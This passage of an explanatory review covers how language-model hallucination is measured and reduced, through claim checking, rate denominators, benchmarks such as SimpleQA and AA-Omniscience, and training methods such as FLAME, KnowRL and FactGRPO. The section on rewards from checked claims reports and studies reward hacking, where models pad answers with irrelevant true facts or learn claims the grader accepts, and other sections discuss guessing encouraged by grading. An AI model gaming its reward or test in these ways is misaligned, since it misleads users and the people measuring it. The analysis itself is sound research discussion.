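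Keeping the claim whole preserves the connection, and this can work better for short texts. Liu and colleagues tested their system, TriQua, on short claims that came with the relevant evidence. A model that checked each claim without splitting it had an F1 of 86.2%, compared with 85.9% for TriQua. With a smaller model, the gap was wider, at 87.6% to 83.5%. Splitting may make claims easier to search for, but this test didn't measure that benefit because the evidence was already provided.

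### Evidence that is missing, old or copied

Some claims are hard to confirm even for a person with a search engine. Song and colleagues searched extensively for evidence on the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, and found nothing for or against it. VeriScore labels such a claim unsupported, the same label it gives a proven falsehood.

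Checking claims against Wikipedia puts obscure subjects at a disadvantage. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the rarest. Much of the drop probably came from real errors, since there is little training text about such people. But their Wikipedia articles may also be shorter, so more true statements would count as unsupported.

Gathering more evidence may not help. In a test by Wang and colleagues, a checker that used the top ten search results caught 16% of the unsupported sentences. With 20 results, it caught 11%, possibly because the extra material was mostly irrelevant. A second search aimed at the undecided parts of a sentence raised the figure from 16% to 52%, but the checker then correctly accepted 89% of the supported sentences instead of 95%.

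Evidence can also be relevant but misleading. Zheng and colleagues mention the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a search returns pages with both years, and a model can easily pick the wrong one. Old pages cause a similar problem. If an answer names someone as the current director of a laboratory, and the top result is a staff page from before she retired, the checker will mark the claim as supported.

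Sometimes the evidence contains the same error as the answer. PerplexityAI wrote that Sajid Nadiadwala had won several awards for best debut director for the film *Kick*. His Wikipedia article contained the same claim and cited a news story that didn't support it, but a table in the Wikipedia article listed only one award. Min and colleagues noticed the contradiction, but a checker that retrieved only the sentence about several awards would have marked the claim as supported.

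The web makes this worse because sites copy from each other. If an obituary wrongly said that Kvarnholt had won the Sundmark Medal and three websites repeated it, a search would return four pages that agree but amount to one source. A program that looks only at short extracts is unlikely to notice this. Checking the medal's list of recipients would expose the error, but the systems described here don't routinely do that.

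### What the answer leaves out

A claim-level check examines only the claims an answer makes, so it can't find omissions. Min and colleagues illustrate this with a short, factually accurate biography of Mary I of England. It covers her parents, her exclusion from the succession and the humiliation of being declared illegitimate, but doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

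Recall counts claims without regard to their importance, so it doesn't solve this problem. If someone added ten true but trivial claims about Kvarnholt's schooldays to her biography, 18 of its 20 claims would be supported. With a K of 20, its precision, recall and F1@K would all be 0.90, even if it left out her most important discovery.

A checker could instead compare the answer with a list of facts that it ought to contain. Liu and colleagues mention a 2025 system, VeriFact, that estimates recall using lists written by people and language models. They chose not to measure recall because deciding what belongs on the list is subjective. Writing a list for Kvarnholt would also require knowing her work well, and someone asking a chatbot who she was probably wouldn't.

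## Measuring how often a model is wrong

Claim-by-claim checking gives a score for one answer. To measure how often a model is wrong in general, a tester has to check many answers and divide the number of errors by some total, and the choice of total can determine which model looks better. This is easiest to see with questions that have one short answer, because the model can only be right, be wrong, or decline to answer.

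### What to divide by

Suppose two models are asked the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 500 right and 450 wrong, and declines 50. Model B gets 450 right and 150 wrong, and declines 400.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers among all questions (accuracy) | 50% | 45% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 45% | 15% |
| Right answers among attempted questions | 53% | 75% |
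| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 90% | 27% |

Model A is more accurate, but it gives three times as many wrong answers. Researchers have used "hallucination rate" for both kinds of figure, the 45% and the 90%, so a reader who sees only the number can't tell what it measures.

A user who can't check the answers should look at accuracy among attempted questions. Model A is wrong on almost half the questions it attempts, and model B is wrong on a quarter. Someone who can check answers easily may still prefer model A because it gives 50 more correct answers. The last row covers the questions that each model didn't answer correctly. Model A nearly always gives a false answer to these, while model B usually declines to answer.

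That last measure can get worse when a model improves. If model B learns the answers to 200 questions it used to decline, it has 650 right, 150 wrong and 200 declined. Wrong answers are now 150 of the 350 questions it didn't get right, or 43%, up from 27%, although it makes the same mistakes as before.

Real models can differ as much as these invented ones. *Why language models hallucinate* compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first.

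### Why pretraining leaves errors

The research paper behind that article proposes that models make such errors because producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound for birthdays, described earlier, is a special case of this argument.

To make this precise, they imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The task is to say which are true. A language model can take this test without any extra training. It accepts a statement if it would produce that statement with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. If V is the number of true statements, then

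error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test it gets wrong) − V/E − miscalibration

Miscalibration here is the gap between how often accepted statements appear in the model's output and how often they appear in real text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small.

The proof limits how often the model can make each of two mistakes, accepting false statements and rejecting true ones. Every false statement that the model accepts has a probability above 1/E, so the share of false statements it accepts can't be larger than its probability of producing one of them. If the model is well calibrated, the statements it rejects are as common in its output as in real text. The false ones count toward its error rate. The true ones each have a probability of at most 1/E, so together they have at most V/E. Therefore the share of falsehoods accepted plus the share of truths rejected is at most the error rate plus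 V/E. Since half the test is true and half is false, the share of the test that the model gets wrong is half the sum of those two shares.

In one example, a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

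A model might fail the test because it lacks facts or because it is badly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering, counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the task is hard partly because models take in text as tokens, such as "SEE", rather than as single letters.

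The bound covers only well-calibrated models, so it may not apply to a finished chatbot. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else would never state a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues therefore need a separate explanation for the errors that remain after tuning.

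### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Their explanation is that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right that Kvarnholt completed her doctorate in 1949, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and declining scores none. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than declining, so developers who tune a model to do well on such tests will encourage it to guess.

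Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that contains invented facts. The researchers don't expect new hallucination tests to help much on their own, because a model that declines when it doesn't know the answer would do well on the new test but lose ground on all the established ones.

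They propose a penalty for wrong answers on the established tests. The question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a number such as 0.75. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 80% confidence it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

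The penalty changes the ranking of models A and B:

| Threshold t | Penalty per wrong answer | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 300 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −850 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3,550 | −900 |

Model B scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds a sixth of a point. At a threshold of 0.9, both models would have scored better by declining every question.

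The table is calculated as if each model gave the same answers at every threshold. A model that can judge its own confidence should decline more often as the threshold rises, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question. Otherwise, a cautious model scores best under one penalty and a bold model under another. Stating the threshold makes it possible for a single model to be the best at every threshold, and a tester can vary it to see whether the model adjusts. Developers can also use such penalties as training rewards, as the next section describes.

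### Objections to this account

Guessing earns more points under right-or-wrong grading as a matter of arithmetic. Whether this explains how actual chatbots behave depends on how much developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which the paper doesn't measure experimentally. In Hosking and colleagues' study, refusals lowered human raters' overall scores more than any kind of error did, so preference tuning might still encourage guessing even if every benchmark changed its grading.

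*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that any computable model will inevitably hallucinate. The proof numbers all possible models and all possible questions. It defines the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on, so every model gets at least one question wrong. Kalai and colleagues had already answered earlier claims of this kind with their example of a program that looks up answers and declines when it finds none.

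The disagreement is mostly about definitions. In Mohsin and colleagues' proof, any output that differs from the true answer is a hallucination, so "I don't know" counts as one. For Kalai and colleagues, a model that declines to answer has failed to help but hasn't said anything false. The proof also defines the truth to contradict the models, so it doesn't show how often a model would be wrong about real questions.

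Another problem is who should choose the threshold. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but a wrong date matters more on a memorial plaque than in a pub quiz, and the person writing the benchmark doesn't know how the answers will be used. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but reply that even an arbitrary threshold makes the grading fair as long as the model is told what it is.

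Their scheme also has no category for a hedged answer such as "I think it was 1949, but I'm not certain", which is often the most useful thing to tell a user. It counts a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, so the Kvarnholt biography would count as an error whether it had two false claims or ten. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also point out that web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still scores better by guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

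### Short-answer benchmarks

Some newer benchmarks do take account of declining. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 questions, and a language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Researchers at Google DeepMind found wrong reference answers, repeated questions and an uneven spread of topics, and reduced the set to 1,000 questions for *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). Its main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy among all questions and accuracy among attempted ones, which simplifies to

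F1 = 2 × right answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

Model A would score 1,000/1,950, or 0.51, and model B 900/1,600, or 0.56, so the more cautious model does better. The score still rewards some guessing. An extra attempt adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction, and adds 2 to the top if it is right, so it raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Model B would therefore gain, on average, from any guess with a better than 28% chance of being right. When the benchmark came out, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, also about 0.56.

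*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), built at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a stricter penalty. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources and removes those that are ambiguous or too easy for leading models. For a question on the heat content of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton to one decimal place, the correct answer is 24.8. A grading model would mark "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

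Models have to answer from memory, without web search. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong. Jackson and colleagues then calculate two main figures besides accuracy:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (partially right + wrong + declined)

The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. Model A would score 5 and model B 30. The hallucination rate is the measure in the last row of the first table, which was 90% for model A and 27% for model B.

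The benchmark was hard for the models of late 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues concede that a model declining every question would have ranked fourth, though even the most cautious model attempted 42% of them.

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, both at 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. By these figures, GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all the questions and Grok 4 on about 39%.

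Scores have risen a lot since then. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first with an index of 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. Artificial Analysis has since labelled a version of the benchmark 1.1, so some of the increase may come from changes to the test.

MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the September list, at 1%. When it didn't give the right answer, it almost always declined to answer or was partially right. The low rate doesn't mean that the model knows much, and few people would choose it as a source of facts.

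The hallucination rate can also make a knowledgeable model look bad. If the index is still calculated in the same way, Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 24% of all questions (67% accuracy minus an index score of 43). Its hallucination rate was roughly 73%, because that rate counts only the questions it didn't get right. In the 2025 test, the much weaker Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of only 26%, but it was still wrong on about 22% of all questions. The two models were wrong about equally often, but the newer one answered far more questions correctly and declined far less often when it didn't have the right answer.

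Both benchmarks use questions that are harder than most that people ask a chatbot, and neither allows a search, so their rates don't predict how often a user will get a wrong answer. They are more useful for comparing how much models know and whether they decline to answer when they should. Neither benchmark includes long conversations, which a benchmark called HalluHard covers.

### Two figures for GPT-6 Astra

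When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two sources reported very different drops in hallucination rate from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported a fall from 12.2% to 4.2%, while Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% to 51%.

The higher figures come from AA-Omniscience, with both models at their highest reasoning setting. They give wrong answers as a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Accuracy also rose by four percentage points, so the lower rate didn't come only from declining to answer questions the model used to get right. If accuracy rose from 56% to 60%, for example, wrong answers would have fallen from about 40% of all questions (92% of 44%) to about 20% (51% of 40%).

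The lower figures come from a table row labelled "Internal hallucination benchmark" in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI doesn't define the benchmark or explain what the percentages are shares of. The row is among tests of the model's behaviour, such as whether it goes beyond what the user authorised. Elsewhere, OpenAI says that in a "capability-hallucination evaluation" Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its own capabilities. Since 12.2% is about three times 4.2%, the row probably reports that evaluation. An error would then be something like a claim that the model can send an email when it has no access to an email account, and the figures would be weak evidence of whether the model gets the date of a doctorate right.

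This is an inference from the layout and the numbers, and OpenAI may have meant something else. Either way, "hallucination rate" in a news report suggests false statements in general, but the published table doesn't support that reading. Both sets of figures can be correct because they measure different things on different questions.

### Tests on users' prompts

Developers can make tests more like everyday use by giving models prompts that people actually typed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. It says that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to repeat the reported ones, especially when it has little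 time to reason. The two smaller models that followed on 22 September, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, also improved on their predecessors.

OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use, because it chose cases where models tend to go wrong. The choice of cases may also favour new models. If two models are equally accurate but make different mistakes, the newer one will do better on a test made up only of conversations in which the older one made a mistake. The size of this effect here depends on how many of the reported errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol and similar models.

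Another gap, which no choice of denominator can fix, is that users can only report errors they notice. Someone who believes that Kvarnholt won the Sundmark Medal won't report the claim, so the test probably contains too few of the convincing errors that do the most damage.

OpenAI has also used prompts meant to represent typical ChatGPT conversations. The news site Aigazine summarises the results for three models from 2025:

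| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The percentages for responses are much higher because a response contains several claims, any of which could be wrong. The size of an improvement also depends on the measure. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the error rate fell by 47% when counted by claim and by 34% when counted by response.

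A language model with web access did the grading, and when errors are this rare, the grader's own mistakes can greatly distort the measured error rate. Suppose 50 of 10,000 claims are false, a true error rate of 0.5%. The grader catches 30 of them but also wrongly marks 50 of the 9,950 true claims as false, or one in 199. The measured error rate is then 0.8%, and most of the 80 claims marked as false are true. A developer can still use such a grader to compare two models if it makes mistakes at similar rates on both. To trust the rate itself, someone has to check a sample of the claims the grader marked as false and a sample of those it accepted.

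### News answers judged by journalists

People can grade the answers themselves if they have enough time and know the subject. The largest audit of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

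The 2025 study "News Integrity in AI Assistants" found at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers to questions about the news, and some kind of problem in 81%. Significant problems with sourcing, such as missing or misleading attribution, affected 31% of the answers, and significant problems with accuracy affected 20%, so the 45% isn't a rate of factual errors. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. Some inaccurate answers were out of date, such as when ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death.

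Even the 20% is several times the share of responses with major errors in OpenAI's tests, but both figures could be right. The journalists tested assistants from the first half of 2025 on news, which changes too quickly for a model to rely on what it learned in training, while OpenAI's prompts covered many subjects. The judges also had different standards. A journalist who covers a story may spot a distortion that a grading model with a few search results would accept. But broadcasters have a stake in how assistants credit their work, which could make them stricter about sourcing than an ordinary reader would be. This is less of a concern for the accuracy figure, because whether an assistant names the right pope doesn't depend on who is judging.

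## Training a model for factual accuracy

A developer who can measure how many of a model's claims are false can train the model on that measurement instead of, or alongside, raters' preferences. The developer can use fact-check scores to decide which of two answers the model should prefer, or calculate a reward from the checked claims during training. Some methods also reward the model for declining to answer when it would probably be wrong. The researchers who proposed these methods reported large reductions in errors. However, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five of the methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and found little of the reported improvement.

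### Preference pairs ranked by fact-checks

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) built preference pairs from fact-check scores for Llama 2, Meta's open model with 70 billion parameters. Many requests, such as one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, don't call for facts, so the model first picked out those that did. It wrote four answers to each. A program then split the answers into claims, checked each claim against retrieved evidence and calculated each answer's precision, the share of its claims that were correct. The answer with the highest precision became the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest became the rejected one.

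The researchers used DPO to train the model on these pairs and on pairs ranked by how well the answers followed instructions. They dropped a factual pair if its two answers' scores for following instructions differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale. Otherwise, the model might have learned to be accurate by being less helpful.

They tested the result on biographies of 183 people:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Erroneous facts per biography | Average precision |
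|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human-written answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| The same, then ordinary preference tuning | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

Ordinary preference tuning made the biographies longer and added more errors than correct facts. FLAME kept the extra correct facts and avoided most of the extra errors, so its precision was 5.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary tuning. Its answers were about as helpful, with GPT-4 rating them better in 51.2% of comparisons. When the researchers left out the ordinary preference pairs and used a standard fine-tuned model, precision was similar (47.1%), but GPT-4 rated the answers better in only 40.8% of comparisons.

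The pretrained model, given five sample biographies in its input, reached 53.1%, higher than any of these. FLAME therefore recovered only part of the accuracy that the model had lost through tuning.

### Why accurate examples can increase errors

FLAME also changes fine-tuning. For requests that need facts, it trains the model on the pretrained model's own answers instead of human-written ones, even though people can look things up and write more accurate answers. Lin and colleagues chose this approach because of a pilot study with a smaller, seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

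The pilot used two sets of training biographies. The model wrote one set from memory, with a precision of 39.1%, and the other using retrieved documents, with a precision of 55.4%. The model was then trained on one set or the other and tested without documents.

| Training | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on biographies from memory | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuning on biographies written with documents | 35.7% |
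| DPO on biographies from memory, ranked by fact-check | 41.6% |
| DPO preferring biographies written with documents to those from memory | 23.5% |

The model trained on the more accurate examples was less accurate. Lin and colleagues think the likely reason is that the documents contained facts that were new to the model. If a training example gives 1953 as the year of Edda Kvarnholt's doctorate and the model has no information about her, training makes "1953" more probable in that sentence. It also reinforces a general tendency to supply an exact year without any basis for it. When a user asks about another obscure chemist, the model then supplies a year that is probably wrong. Examples that the model could have written from memory don't reinforce this tendency as strongly.

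This explanation is an inference, because the researchers didn't measure which facts were new to the model, but the counts of errors and correct facts fit it well. After fine-tuning on the document-based biographies, the model made 23.7 errors per biography and got 13.5 facts right. After further training with DPO, it made 34.9 errors and got 12.7 facts right. This suggests that it learned to write in more detail without learning the facts it needed to do so accurately. The tuning was brief and covered only a few hundred people, so a model might still learn new facts from much more training.

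### Errors in reasoning models

Training a model to reason may raise its error rate as well. Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, compared existing models with counterparts that had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning or had learned to imitate a model that had. In their main comparison, the reasoning models did much worse on three tests of hallucination. A wider table of results includes an exception. These are the percentages of truthful or correct answers:

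| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | GPT-4o | o1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 53.0 | 45.2 | 59.0 | 62.4 |
| HaluEval-QA | 70.6 | 51.8 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
| HalluQA | 59.1 | 51.1 | 53.1 | 56.0 |

DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse than its counterpart on all three tests, but OpenAI's did better on all three, so reasoning training doesn't always increase errors. These comparisons also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models in a pair can differ in other ways.

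The results for small models are harder to interpret. In HaluEval-QA, the model has to say which of two answers is correct, so random choice would score about 50%. A seven-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 scored 11.6%. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain a score so far below chance, and some of the model's answers may not have been in a usable form.

Li and Ng suggest three causes that arise when the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If the model is right once in 100 attempts, the other 99 provide no signal, so training progresses in erratic jumps. The model also has to keep trying varied answers, including false ones, to find correct ones. And if it always gives the same wrong answer, it always gets 0, so nothing pushes it towards a different one. These arguments explain how training could fail to remove errors, but they don't prove that it adds any.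 Another, simpler cause may be that this kind of reward encourages guessing, because it gives no credit for "I don't know".

One way to train a model for factual accuracy is to check each sentence of its reasoning against evidence. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. Training a small Qwen model this way raised its score on TruthfulQA from 38% to 58%. The method needs relevant documents for each factual training question. The researchers took these documents from existing collections.

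### Rewards from checked claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found the same weakness in long answers. DeepSeek-R1's precision averaged 44.7% over six sets of questions, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The team then tried to train a model to use reasoning to give more accurate answers, with a reward based on checked claims.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO. For every answer the model wrote during training, VeriScore extracted the claims and checked them with web searches. The original version of VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for training. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by running many steps at once, but the checking alone required 32 specialised graphics processors.

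If an answer has T claims, of which S are supported, its reward is

S/(1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W

The first term is close to precision. The second measures detail and grows with the number of supported claims. W, the relevance term, is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to the reference model's answer and 0 if not. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

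Eight of the ten claims in the biography of Kvarnholt are supported, so its first term is 8/11, or 0.73. If the model pads the biography with ten true claims about the history of Gothenburg, which is a form of reward hacking, the first term rises to 18/21, or 0.86, although the wrong date and the false medal are still there and half the biography is now off topic.

Deleting the two false claims would earn slightly more (8/9, or 0.89), but the model would have to identify them first, while padding only requires adding safe facts. On average, an extra claim raises the first term whenever its chance of being supported is higher than the term's current value, so for this biography any claim with a better than 73% chance is worth adding, whatever it is about.

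Chen and colleagues included the detail term to stop a model from keeping its precision high by saying very little. It rewards irrelevant facts as much as relevant ones, so it doesn't prevent padding. Only the relevance term discourages padding. In the main version of the model, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1. If the judge prefers the original biography to the reference answer but doesn't prefer the padded biography to it, the padded version still gets a higher reward, 0.86 compared with 0.83 for the original.

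The researchers saw this kind of behaviour early on. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed correct facts about immigration law. They then compared several versions of the reward. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

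| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | (50%) |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision also had the least popular answers. The researchers found that its answers included true but general statements that had little to do with the question, which inflated its score. Adding the relevance term, even with a small weight, made the answers more popular than the untrained model's and still left a gain of 23.1 points in precision. A bonus of 0.1 can matter because GRPO compares answers to the same question, and their rewards may otherwise be similar.

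*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the same problem with a penalty for long or redundant answers and a separate reward model for general quality. A length penalty would discourage padding, but it would also penalise useful answers that need to be long.

Because of the cost, Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers. VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final scores, though it used different language models to check the claims. Part of the gain could therefore come from the trained model learning to write claims that VeriScore tends to accept.

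### Credit for declining to answer

A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing. A training reward can avoid this by giving more credit for declining to answer than for a wrong answer, but less than for a right one. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gave 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. It also added a point for the correct format or deducted one for the wrong format, and added up to one more for the share of facts in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supported.

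Ignoring those additions, a model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

Declining earns 1, so answering is better only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above 2/3. At 50% confidence, an answer earns 0.5 points on average, so the model should decline. Subtracting 1 from all three rewards gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −2 for a wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a threshold of 2/3. The subtraction doesn't affect GRPO, which uses only the difference between each reward and the group's average.

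Suppose the model answers the question about Kvarnholt's doctorate four times, giving a wrong year three times and declining once. The reward for declining is above the average of −0.5, so training makes declining more likely and the wrong years less likely, even though no attempt gave the correct year.

Ren and colleagues tested this on a seven-billion-parameter model that imitates DeepSeek-R1, using 300 questions from SimpleQA:

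| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.7% | 83.3% | 9.0% |
| KnowRL | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| KnowRL with −1 for declining | 1.0% | 78.7% | 20.3% |

Training with KnowRL replaced about a quarter of the model's wrong answers with refusals but did not increase its correct answers, which stayed at five out of 300 questions. This is still an improvement for users who can't check the answers. Wrong answers fell by 20 percentage points in this test, but by only 14 when the model answered each question five times with some randomness.

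The last row shows that if declining to answer scores the same as a wrong answer, guessing once again earns more reward on average than declining. Under this scoring, the model became more cautious early in training but later returned to guessing.

Ren and colleagues emphasise checking the reasoning, but their own tests give this step less support. A version without it got 60.7% of the SimpleQA questions wrong, only three points more than the full method. On a Chinese counterpart of SimpleQA, the version without the check got 41.0% wrong, against 58.3% for the full method, because it declined to answer more often.

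### Rebuilding five methods

These projects used different models, questions and scores, so their results can't be compared directly. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME, KnowRL and Chen and colleagues' method, which they call FactGRPO, along with two others, FactAlign and FAITH. FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable based on a fact-check. FAITH estimates whether the model has the knowledge a question requires and adds that estimate to the prompt.

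They first followed each original paper as closely as they could, though some of the code and data were unavailable. They could not fully reproduce any of the five.

| Measure | Original paper | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: gain in biography precision over ordinary tuning | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME: how often a judge prefers it to ordinary tuning | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign: change in F1@100 after retraining a small model | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
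| FactGRPO: gain in biography precision | 21.2 points | 1.1 points |
| FAITH without its retrieval step: average gain in precision | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

Several of these failures may have causes other than a bad method. The FactAlign retraining left out part of the original training data, and the originally released model did improve on its starting point, by 2.7 points. FactGRPO got about a tenth of its original training. FLAME's lower helpfulness could be due to substitute reward models or a newer judge.

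Amatya and colleagues reproduced KnowRL's reported gain when they tested the released model. Training raised accuracy on SimpleQA from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published rise from 1.9% to 4.6%. But this accuracy counts only the questions a model attempted. The trained model declined 93% of the 500 questions, so it got only two right, compared with nine for the original model.

When the researchers trained KnowRL themselves, the model ended up declining to answer 97% to 100% of the training questions in four runs. In another run, with an extra fine-tuning stage and a lower learning rate, it almost never declined. The reward helps explain the high refusal rates, because declining every time is the best policy on questions that a model hardly ever gets right. A developer who wants a useful assistant would have to include enough questions that the model can answer, and the model would have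 to distinguish them from those it can't.

### The common comparison

Next, Amatya and colleagues used each of the five methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on the same questions. The SimpleQA percentages are based on 1,000 questions and the TruthfulQA percentages on 817. The last column is F1@20 for 490 biographies, counting only supported claims that are relevant to the question.

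| Model | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: declined | TruthfulQA: right | Biographies: F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.036 |

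The "untrained" model was not trained with any of the five methods, although Meta had already tuned it to follow instructions. None of the methods improved on it substantially. The model trained with FLAME made fewer errors on SimpleQA by declining to answer slightly more often. The one trained with FactGRPO got 18 more questions right but 380 more wrong.

Two improvements were statistically significant, both on the biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. FAITH raised precision from 28.3% to 37.2%, but only because its biographies were so short. Its fine-tuning examples were short answers to quiz questions, and the average biography shrank from 274 words to three. FactGRPO's F1@20 was 0.017 higher than the untrained model's, a tiny gain that was no longer significant when the researchers changed K from 20 to 23.

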